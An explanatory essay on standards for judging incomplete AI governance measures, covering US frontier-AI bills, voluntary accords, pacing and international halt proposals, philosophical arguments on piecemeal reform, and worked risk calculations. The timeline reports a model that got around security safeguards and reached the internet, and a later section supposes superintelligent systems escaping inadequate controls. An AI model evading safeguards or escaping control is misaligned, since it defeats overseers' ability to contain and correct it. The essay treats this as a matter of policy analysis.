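# Judging partial AI governance measures: by what standard should incomplete safety rules and voluntary commitments be evaluated?

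## What is a partial AI governance measure, and what would a full solution be?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and institutions that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most AI safety measures that governments and companies have adopted so far are partial. A partial measure is a rule, commitment or institution that reduces a risk, or prepares for reducing it, but that even its supporters do not expect to be enough on its own.

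People often reach opposite verdicts on such measures. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI safety bill. Obernolte called it "an important step", the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said it "falls short", and the tech trade group NetChoice found its auditing rules too aggressive, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

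### The basic terms

The draft dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A law needs a more precise definition, so legislators usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, often combined with a revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 after the June draft, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes a threshold ten times lower in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Duties would begin at 10²⁵ operations for companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research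 and development.

Most rules for frontier AI rely on safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the framework specifies the protections the company must have in place before releasing it. Companies first wrote these policies voluntarily, and Anthropic calls its own a responsible scaling policy. Disclosure laws in states such as California and New York then required the largest developers to publish them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in the American states and abroad on regulating frontier AI through published frameworks.

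Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier AI, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

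Nearly every argument about a national AI law in the United States involves preemption, which means barring states from making their own rules on the same matter. A federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Supporters of a single rulebook answer that fifty sets of requirements are costly and sometimes contradictory. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a tech trade association, wanted one harmonised standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responded to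 the three-year bar by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### How a measure can be incomplete

One common gap is that a measure covers few actors. The FRONTIER Act is deliberately narrow, and one of its sponsors praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus makes sense as long as dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing power, but it would make much less sense if somebody found a way to train one without that much.

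A measure can also cover few risks. Days before the June draft appeared, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call describes as cyber reviews. A model that passed such a review could still be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping to design a pathogen.

Other measures cover the right companies and risks but require little of the companies. California's 2025 law mainly requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Disclosure can reveal a danger, but someone else must then act to remove it.

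The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has a different weakness. It demands a good deal but lacks enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers it requires: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no force of law and sets no penalties, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains.

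Finally, a measure can start late. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The audits and the duties to publish a framework and report incidents begin on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Whether eighteen months is a long wait depends on how fast one expects AI to advance. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, such systems may already exist when the Illinois audits begin. A measure can also end early. The June draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute but ended its authority after three years.

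A measure that is strong in one respect can be weak in another. The Illinois law is demanding but slow to take effect, while the White House accord took effect at once but nobody can enforce it. Ranking them requires deciding which weakness matters more, and that depends on what one thinks would be enough.

### What different people count as enough

The most demanding target is an international halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) as a threat to human survival, proposes one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, they would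 verify compliance by tracking AI chips. People would keep access to today's AI applications. The halt would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. By this standard, any law that lets companies keep training ever more capable models is partial, however well the authorities enforce it.

A second proposal would slow development instead of halting it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the "least bad plan" it knows of. *AI 2040* is written as a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

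Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes how it would work. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Then they trace existing chips, 98.5% of which could be found by the plan's estimate, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They keep those systems inside secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They go further only when they are very sure of the solution.

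Alexander explains why the plan does not call for going as slowly as possible. Treaties weaken over time. New START, the nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips could perhaps build something decisive with them after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a cheater needs less hardware each year.

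*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also describes a stricter variant, Plan S, which it considers preferable for anyone who expects the deal to be stable and doubts that more capable AI early on would help with safety. The authors suspect that even a well-run Plan S could collapse into another race within about a decade.

Critics call Plan A unrealistic. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo defended it in Axios' *First look*, saying it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. Plan A aims to be sufficient, which is a separate merit from being achievable.

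Amodei's target is closer to ordinary regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei wrote that the disclosure laws his company had supported "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible at the time. He offered the aviation model only for the present stage of AI, arguing that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes and would then need harsher rules. By November he also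 wanted governments to be able to block the training of some models.

Many people think no emergency measure is needed. The legal scholar Asress Adimi Gikay, one of the more careful among them, complains in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024) that the signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk never explained how AI would cause it. He also notes that some signatories might gain from regulation that burdened their competitors. He prefers the British approach to the European Union's single comprehensive act. In Britain, existing regulators each apply a few common principles in their own sector and adjust as evidence comes in. He thinks small steps are the right way to regulate and need not lead to anything larger. Others object mainly to what would be lost by delay. They include the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as it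 can. Alexander expects them to protest against Plan A for that reason. Trump has said that the United States should not "stifle" AI with regulation.

### Falling short of what?

These targets differ so much that a full solution for one person is a partial measure for another. Amodei, for example, thinks his testing regime fits the dangers of 2026. Someone who shares MIRI's view would see it as a system for licensing a race that ought to stop. By Plan A's standard, it lacks the most important element, an agreement with China. A reader persuaded by Gikay could call it excessive, since two of the four dangers it covers rest on forecasts about what AI may become.

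Even Plan A has drawn this complaint. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who wants a ban on AI research wrote that the plan "falls short" because it would not stop researchers from publishing a far more efficient learning algorithm. Another participant called this overstated and pointed to the plan's efforts to slow such progress. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there were the political will for them, and said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Saying that a measure falls short therefore conveys little unless the speaker also says what goal it falls short of.

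There is no agreed definition of adequate AI regulation. The best-known indices track activity, not whether anyone is safer as a result. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combines 28 indicators of how far governments have put its AI principles into practice, and Stanford University's AI Index tracks bills, laws and enforcement actions. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what regulators do, how companies behave, and what happens to the underlying problem. He argues that the best indicators almost always measure the problem itself, which is hard to do when the problem is a catastrophe that has not happened. Bank regulators found a workable substitute in the Basel accords, which translate the goal of safe banks into capital requirements that an auditor can check, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

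The June draft bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition identifies which dangers a developer should manage, but not how improbable such an event has to become before the safeguards are good enough. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", as reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but that phrase doesn't set a number either. Gikay doubts that a precise formula for the severity and probability of such risks is realistic. If he is right, people will continue to set the acceptable level of risk by judgement and to differ on what it should be.

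### From the 2023 commitments to late 2026

- **July 2023.** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes its first responsible scaling policy.
- **2024.** The European Union adopts its AI Act. The California legislature passes SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
- **1 July 2025.** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
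- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signs a narrower law, SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).
- **18 November 2025.** MIRI publishes its draft international agreement.
- **December 2025.** New York enacts its RAISE Act. Trump signs an executive order that directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
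- **June 2026.** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft bill, and Amodei proposes aviation-style testing.
- **July 2026.** Illinois enacts its audit law, the AI Futures Project publishes Plan A, and Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **September 2026.** OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Six companies sign the White House accord.
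- **16 October 2026.** *Politico* publishes a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, recounts.
- **November 2026.** Democrats win both houses of Congress. Trahan outlines a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws standing, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.
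- **30 November 2026.** Amodei announces Anthropic's training delay. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

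## Which standards can an incomplete reform be judged by?

A hypothetical law on frontier AI covers four large companies. Each must publish its safety test results before releasing a new model, and the fine for not publishing is $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The law sets no minimum result, so a company may release a model that does badly on the tests.

Nobody can know all the facts needed to judge a real law, so this example assumes them. Suppose the legislature will not return to the subject for three years. Over that time, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 5% without the law and 4% with it, because companies fix some faults that they would rather not publish. An acceptable level would be 0.1%. The law's supporters could have put the same effort into a stricter bill requiring outside testers to approve each model. That bill had a 40% chance of passing and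 would have cut the risk to 1%. All four companies publish on time. Legislators can now cite the results, which raises the chance of a strict law after the three years from 30% to 35%.

There are at least five standards by which one could judge the law, and it passes three of them.

| Standard | What one compares | Verdict on the invented law |
|---|---|---|
| Full-solution | The remaining risk with the acceptable level of risk | Fails: 4% is forty times the acceptable level |
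| Improvement | The situation with the law and the situation without it | Passes: 4% instead of 5% |
| Best-alternative | The law and the best other use of the same political effort, money and time | Fails: the stricter bill would have left an average risk of 3.4% |
| Trajectory | The chance of stronger measures later, with the law and without it | Passes: 35% instead of 30% |
| Compliance | What the companies did and what the law told them to do | Passes: all four published |

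The 3.4% is the average of the stricter bill's two possible outcomes, weighted by their chances (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5%). If that bill had had only a 20% chance of passing, the average would have been 4.2%, and the publication law would have been the better use of the effort. The two options are equal when the stricter bill has a 25% chance of passing. Two people can therefore share the best-alternative standard, agree completely about the dangers of AI, and still judge the publication law differently because one of them thinks the stricter bill is more likely to pass.

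These verdicts don't contradict each other, because each rests on a different comparison. One can also change without the others. If one company chose to pay $1 million rather than publish an embarrassing result, the law would fail the compliance standard. But the other three companies' results would still be public, and the risk might still be lower than without the law.

The improvement and trajectory standards overlap. The improvement verdict in the table covers only the first three years. Anyone who extends the baseline (what would have happened without the measure) beyond that point has to include the strict law that might follow, so the trajectory becomes part of the improvement. Keeping the standards separate is still useful because an evaluator can sometimes observe a law's direct effects within a few years, but needs a political forecast to estimate its effect on later laws.

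Compliance is usually the easiest thing to check. An auditor can read the law and look for the published results without estimating what would have happened otherwise. The auditor can also find out early that a rule is being ignored. As Coglianese uses the term, however, compliance concerns how companies behave and does not establish what happens to the underlying problem. Companies can comply fully with an undemanding rule without reducing the danger.

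The full-solution standard makes most sense where a nearly complete solution is worth very little. A dam across nine tenths of a valley, for example, holds back no water. If a catastrophe would be irreversible, people also have good reason to care about how much risk remains as well as how much has been removed. Another reason for caution is the theorem of the second best in economics, which holds that removing one flaw while others remain can make things worse. The standard's weakness is that it cannot rank measures that fail it. A law that cut the risk in the example from 5% to 0.2% would fail just as the publication law does, although it would remove nearly all of the risk.

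### Comparing options that really exist

The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for judging real institutions against perfect ones. He accused fellow economist Kenneth Arrow of taking this approach in 1969, as Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* recounts. Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in invention, so government or some other body that does not seek profit would have to pay for research. Demsetz objected that a gap between the market and an ideal does not show whether government would do better. He recommended choosing "between alternative real institutional arrangements" instead, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces.

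Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach made three mistakes especially likely, and Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his names for them. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is assuming that government must do better than a flawed market, without looking at how governments actually fund research. The "fallacy of the free lunch" is treating an unavoidable cost as waste. For example, no insurer covers inventors against every risk of failure, but such insurance would be expensive to provide, so its absence may not be a defect. The "people could be different" fallacy is blaming an institution for something that would disappear only if people changed, such as the tendency of insured people to take less care.

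This is the best argument for the improvement and best-alternative standards. On Demsetz's view, a critic who wants to reject the invented law because it leaves a 4% risk would also have to name another bill, examine its faults just as closely, and estimate its chances of passing.

Even Demsetz may not have managed this. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) finds it ironic that Demsetz's article on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow, analysed only one institution although it was presented as a comparison of several. Cole says the article "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach. People can easily examine the arrangement they dislike closely and take the alternative more or less on trust.

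Demsetz's method also leaves open which alternatives count as real. A bill can look hopeless simply because few people have worked for it, and evaluators who consider only what could pass this year will nearly always favour modest measures. But if they consider anything physically possible, they return to the nirvana approach of comparing reforms with an ideal.

In *The Science of 'Muddling' Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) describes two ways an administrator could make policy on inflation. With the root method, the administrator lists every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, then rates every possible policy by how well it serves them all. Lindblom argues that this works only for very simple problems, because nobody has the time or information to compare so many values and outcomes.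 In practice, administrators use the branch method. They pick a manageable goal, such as steady prices, compare a few policies that differ a little from the present one, choose one, and expect to return to the problem soon. University of Utah's *Muddling Through* explains that officials using the root method settle their values before they study policies, while those using the branch method do both together.

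An advantage of the branch method is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals supported it to strengthen federal welfare programmes, and conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. If each side had insisted on settling the ultimate goal first, they might not have agreed on any policy. A publication law could likewise attract both people who want to halt AI and people who only want investors to be well informed.

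But Lindblom conceded that his method can miss excellent policies just because no earlier step suggested them. His argument is therefore strong as a description of how to decide with little time and knowledge. It gives less reason to think that the best available option will always be close to current policy.

### Mistakes, small steps and Sen's mountains

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, preferred small reforms because reformers make mistakes. The software blogger leontrolski (2022), in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, reposted a 1940 lecture in which Popper contrasts the utopian politician, who wants a blueprint of the ideal society before acting, with the piecemeal politician, who looks for the most urgent evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. People can agree much more easily that unemployment is bad than on what a perfect society would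 be like. If a reform of one institution goes wrong, the damage is limited and "a re-adjustment not very difficult".

Popper also thought that piecemeal reformers learn more. When they change one thing, they have some chance of seeing what it did, but a sweeping reform changes so many things that nobody can tell which change caused which effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this with his account of science, in which researchers propose a theory, test it, remove its errors and start again.

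Popper's piecemeal politician can keep his ideals and may well have a blueprint in mind. But Popper objected to making action wait for that blueprint, since advocates of a complete solution can keep postponing action until conditions improve. This is a serious objection to the full-solution standard, at least when people use it to decide whether to act at all.

Popper also considered the utopian objection that small experiments teach little about large changes. He answered that anyone who introduces a new tax or a new kind of life insurance is already running an experiment under real conditions. This is convincing for taxes, but some changes work only when everyone makes them at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single morning in 1967, since switching only some vehicles first would have been dangerous.

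It can also be hard to recognise a small step at the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper still regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works. Yet the harms the encyclopedia attributes to Soviet planning, including some 10 million deaths from the collectivisation of farming, resemble those he expected from utopian engineering.

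The logic behind these arguments comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that ranking two options does not require knowing the best one. To find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley, one measures both, and knowing that Everest is taller than either does not help. Laura Valentini, who criticises Sen's approach, summarises his claim as the view that a picture of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing actual ones.

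Sen's mountain example shows that we can compare two options without knowing the ideal. He used wine to show that knowing the ideal is not enough to compare them. Someone who likes red wine best and white second may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, a society can become more like the ideal in one respect and be worse to live in.

Sen's argument works best for clear injustices such as famine, where every serious theory of justice gives the same answer. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) accepts this, and agrees that philosophers spend too much effort on ideals, but denies that the argument extends to every case. For example, two types of welfare state may each be better in some ways, and weighing them requires principles that clear cases don't test. Sen allows that some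 pairs of options have no definite ranking, which leaves a legislator who must choose between them without an answer.

A more serious difficulty arises when steps are hard to reverse. Suppose a town owns a disused railway line. Paving it for cars would ease traffic right away, so a comparison of the town this year with and without the road favours paving. That comparison omits the fact that paving would make a tram line, which the town might badly want in ten years, far more expensive.

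Sen's defenders can reply that one should compare whole futures. His logical point would still hold, because the town doesn't need to know what a perfect transport system would look like. But it does need to know that trams are a serious possibility and roughly how much better they would be than cars, so the comparison now requires a forecast. Popper's argument has the same limit, since it relied on mistakes being easy to correct. A reform that is small when it passes can be hard to undo ten years later, once companies have invested because of it and officials have built careers around it.

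### Judging a step by where it leads

If lost options matter, it is natural to judge a partial reform by where it leads. The philosopher A. John Simmons takes this view in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), which builds on John Rawls's distinction between ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory describes the principles of a just society whose members generally comply with them under reasonably favourable conditions. Nonideal theory deals with what to do when people do not comply or conditions are bad.

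Simmons holds that a reform must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. By effective he means that it helps society reach the ideal in the long run, so an immediate gain in justice is not enough. He uses Sen's own mountain analogy to argue against him on this point. He argues that the relative height of two lower peaks decides between them only if both lie on equally feasible routes to the highest peak, and nobody can pick such a route without knowing which peak is highest. Wiens (2014) says that Simmons and others use ideals as targets, which people may approach by small steps, and to help settle the criteria for evaluating the reforms in between.

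A knee operation shows the appeal of this view. Patients walk worse the week after surgery than the week before, so anyone comparing only those two weeks would advise against the operation. Similarly, a reform may be worth having even if it makes things somewhat worse at first, and a reform with immediate benefits may be a mistake.

Surgeons, however, have seen thousands of healthy knees, and they know that this operation tends to produce them and how often it fails. Simmons's standard requires similar knowledge about society: what the goal is, whether anyone can reach it, which routes lead there, and how likely a given step is to keep the route open. Nobody has seen a perfectly just society. Popper pointed out in 1940 that when an ideal is very distant, people can hardly tell whether a step leads towards it or away from it. He added that people's ideals may change before a long reconstruction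 is finished, in which case the sacrifices made for the original ideal will have been for nothing.

A defender of Simmons can answer that a rough idea of the goal is often enough. A reformer in 1800 could know that a just society would have no slaves without knowing how it would tax land. This reply is good only when the known part of the goal is enough to choose between the options, which it isn't when two reforms both fit that part but lead to different societies.

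Accepting present losses for the sake of a distant gain is also dangerous. Popper warned against treating one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of a later one. Simmons's requirement that each step be morally permissible gives some protection, but a reformer can still cause permissible losses in pursuit of a goal that is never reached.

### A landscape with more than one hill

Gerald Gaus modelled this dispute in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Gaus (2018) restates the model using a society that has to organise the supply of public goods, the supply of private goods, the distribution of income and the distribution of jobs. It can organise each of these four areas through a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3⁴, or 81, possible societies. With ten areas there would be 59,049.

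Gaus imagines an observer whose ideal is a form of market socialism in which the market supplies private goods and people vote on three other matters, including public goods. At present, officials decide on public goods and the market handles everything else. The observer scores each society for justice.

| Arrangement | Justice score | Direction of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Present society | 50 | Starting point |
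| Officials take over the distribution of income | 60 | Away from the ideal |
| Voters take over decisions on public goods | 40 | Towards the ideal |
| The ideal | 100 | Destination |

Voting on public goods makes the society more like the ideal. But the market still sets incomes, so the wealthy can dominate the votes, and the justice score falls to 40. If officials distribute income instead, incomes may become fairer and the score rises to 60. But this gives experts more power and moves the society further from the democratic self-government that the observer ultimately wants. Sometimes people cannot both make the improvement close at hand and pursue the ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls The Choice.

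The dilemma arises because institutions affect each other. Gaus adapted his formal model of it from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose NK model describes how genes combine to determine an organism's fitness. N is the number of genes, and K is the number of other genes that influence the effect of each one. When K is zero, each gene contributes separately, so an organism can reach the best combination by improving one gene at a time. The fitness landscape then has a single peak. When every gene affects every other, changing one can raise or lower fitness unpredictably, and the landscape is rugged, with many peaks of different heights. An organism on a low peak gets worse with any single change, even if a far better combination exists. Gaus argues that societies resemble the rugged case, and that The Choice becomes practically certain as institutions and the links between them multiply.

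We can also use his scores to calculate what chance of success would justify the risk. Suppose a society that moves towards the ideal reaches it with probability *p* and otherwise stays at 40. Its average result is 40 + 60*p*, while the nearby hill gives 60 for certain. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so the society should head for the ideal only if its chance of reaching it is better than that.

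This assumes that a society on the nearby hill stays there for good. If it still has a probability *q* of reaching the ideal later, the hill is worth 60 + 40*q*. With *q* at 10%, the hill is worth 64, and the direct route needs a 40% chance of success to match it. Local improvements are therefore more attractive the less they lock a society in place. The calculation ignores how long each stage lasts, which could matter a great deal to the people living through it.

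Gaus would have doubted that anyone can supply *p*. People understand societies like their own fairly well but have little basis for assigning probabilities to very different ones. He also expected them to revise their ideal as they came closer to it. The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* explains that he therefore thought Sen more right than wrong. The objection to Sen, in its metaphor, is that a climber can tell which way is up without knowing where Everest is, but has no reason to assume that the mountain underfoot is tall. Gaus took this objection seriously but thought the knowledge it calls for was mostly out of reach.

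His own comparison suggests a mixed approach. A manufacturer can have most of its research teams make small improvements to an existing product and let a few try something radical. Without those few teams, it may end up perfecting a product that loses out, as Sony's engineers did with the Betamax video recorder.

Whether a step leads towards the ideal depends on how one measures distance, which complicates the model and weakens Simmons's position as well. By a simple count, the society in which officials distribute income is no further from the ideal than the present one, since both differ from it in three areas. The observer places it further away because of a judgement about bureaucratic power. Gaus notes that someone else could put the same society on the path to the ideal, and so would not face the dilemma. He concludes that reformers with different outlooks can sometimes help each other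 out of a dead end.

David Wiens objected in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2018) that talk of mountains distracts from how people justify their ideals. He also argued that the Open Society, the tolerant and diverse order that Gaus favoured, looks much like the ideals Gaus wanted to dismiss. Gaus answered that his landscape is a formal model that he could restate in mathematical notation. This answer defends his reasoning only for cases that fit the model's assumptions. The model shows how a sensible improvement can lead away from the best result, but we need evidence about a particular reform to know whether it does so.

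### Reforms that change what can happen next

Reformers who cannot plan every step toward their goal may still be able to judge how a measure will affect the next one. The Austrian-French theorist André Gorz worked on this problem in the 1960s, when the European left was divided between supporters of gradual reform and supporters of revolution. Democracy Uprising's *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (2021) explains his alternative, the "non-reformist reform," which brings immediate gains and strengthens a movement for larger changes.

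An ordinary, reformist reform aims for what the existing system can easily accommodate, while a non-reformist one starts from what people need and what ought to be possible. For example, a group of workers might win a pay rise, which is welcome but leaves the employer's power as it was. If they instead win the right to inspect the company's accounts and bargain over pay every year, they might get less money at first, but they will be in a stronger position the next time they negotiate.

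Readers can use Gorz's distinction without sharing his socialism, and it provides the best argument for the trajectory standard. Measures change who has information, money and legal powers, and the people who hold them then take part in the next decision. The invented publication law makes further change easier if researchers and journalists can use the test results to show where the rules are too weak. But it may protect the existing arrangement if the companies design the tests themselves and voters take publication as proof of safety.

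That flexibility is also the idea's weakness. Democracy Uprising concedes that Gorz is sometimes ambiguous and that readers will struggle to find a precise measure of a good demand in his work. Supporters of almost any compromise can claim that it opens the way to further reform. That claim is testable only if they say in advance who will gain which power and what that group is likely to do with it. Historical evidence is then needed to judge whether small steps tend to lead to large ones.

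The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison distinguished between what a person demands and what they expect, which are often confused in these debates. On 1 January 1831, in the first issue of his newspaper *The Liberator*, he withdrew his earlier support for the gradual abolition of slavery and publicly asked pardon for it. He wrote that nobody tells a man whose house is on fire to raise a moderate alarm. Yet he had never said that slavery would fall at a single blow, only that it ought to. Later that year he wrote of immediate abolition that "it will, alas! be gradual abolition in the end", as his children record in their biography, *William Lloyd Garrison* (1885).

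The demand and the forecast were consistent, because the demand concerned what slaveholders owed to the people they enslaved, and the forecast concerned what slaveholders and legislators would do. Garrison also had a practical reason not to weaken the demand, since he believed that calling for gradual abolition would in practice make slavery permanent. If even the abolitionists asked only for slow progress, nobody else would have much reason to hurry. This is the best argument for using the full-solution standard to set goals, even for people who would not use it to decide whether to accept a particular law.

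Garrison did not refuse every smaller measure. On the front page of that first issue, beside his attack on gradualism, he printed a petition asking Congress for the "immediate or gradual" abolition of slavery in the District of Columbia. His biographers admit that this looks inconsistent, but they point out that someone else wrote the petition and that a legislature has to consider how to carry out abolition. They also argue that a demand for gradual abolition was as good a test as any of whether Congress would use its authority over the District. Some who shared his aims thought his harsh language was holding emancipation back, which he denied. Their dispute depends on how legislators and voters respond to an uncompromising demand, so logic alone cannot settle it.

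## When does a measure that falls short achieve nothing, or do harm?

The hypothetical publication law cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% because the example assumed that a little protection reduces risk a little. Many people who apply the full-solution standard to AI reject that assumption.

Some people think that safety controls give no protection until they reach a certain standard. If a superintelligent system could escape from any controls below that standard, a company that built controls to half that standard would have wasted its money. Others think that the world is only as safe as its least careful developer, which economists call a weakest-link problem. For example, when farmers build a ring of dykes around a low island, the sea comes in at the lowest point, so raising a stretch that is already high protects nobody.

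These claims concern how the danger works, not how much danger people will accept. A reformer who accepts no risk above 0.1% can still want every available reduction, so a law can be inadequate but still useful. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), a philosophical paper about theories on which people need only do enough, describes a similar case. If a situation will stay below an absolute threshold for what counts as good enough, whatever anyone does, such a theory can require people to improve it as much as they can.

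### Four developers

Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four avoid disaster is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%. If one developer voluntarily cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 15.1%, a worthwhile reduction from one company's effort.

Now suppose the technology is far more dangerous and each developer has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 99.99%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, a much bigger improvement, the total falls only to 99.91%.

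| Developers that take the step | Total risk if each cuts 5% to 1% | Total risk if each cuts 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 99.99% |
| One | 15.1% | 99.91% |
| Two | 11.5% | 99.19% |
| Three | 7.8% | 92.71% |
| All four | 3.9% | 34.39% |

In the safer world, each developer's step lowers the overall chance of disaster by about the same amount, between 3.4 and 3.9 percentage points. In the dangerous world, almost nine tenths of the benefit comes only when the last developer takes its step. In general, one developer's step lowers the overall chance of disaster by the cut in its own risk multiplied by the chance that none of the others causes a disaster. That second chance is 86% in the safer world and 0.1% in the dangerous one. Two people who agree about what a company did can therefore disagree about whether it mattered if they disagree about how risky the other developers are.

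By the same arithmetic, an executive who thinks rivals are almost certain to cause a disaster will see little safety benefit in holding back, and may conclude that the company might as well compete.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all four developers use the same training method and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is only 5%, but it stays at 5% even if one company cuts its risk to 1%. The developers also react to each other. If the other three respond to one company's caution by speeding up, and each of their risks rises from 5% to about 6.3%, the increase cancels the whole benefit. If they copy the safeguards instead and each of their risks falls to 3%, the total drops to 9.6%. These reactions can easily matter more than the original step, so a calculation that leaves them out may even be wrong about whether the step raises or lowers the total risk.

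### Plans that have to stop everyone

People who want an international halt think the real world is closer to the dangerous column. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement opens with the claim that if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. If that is right, one company's caution protects people only from that company's own products.

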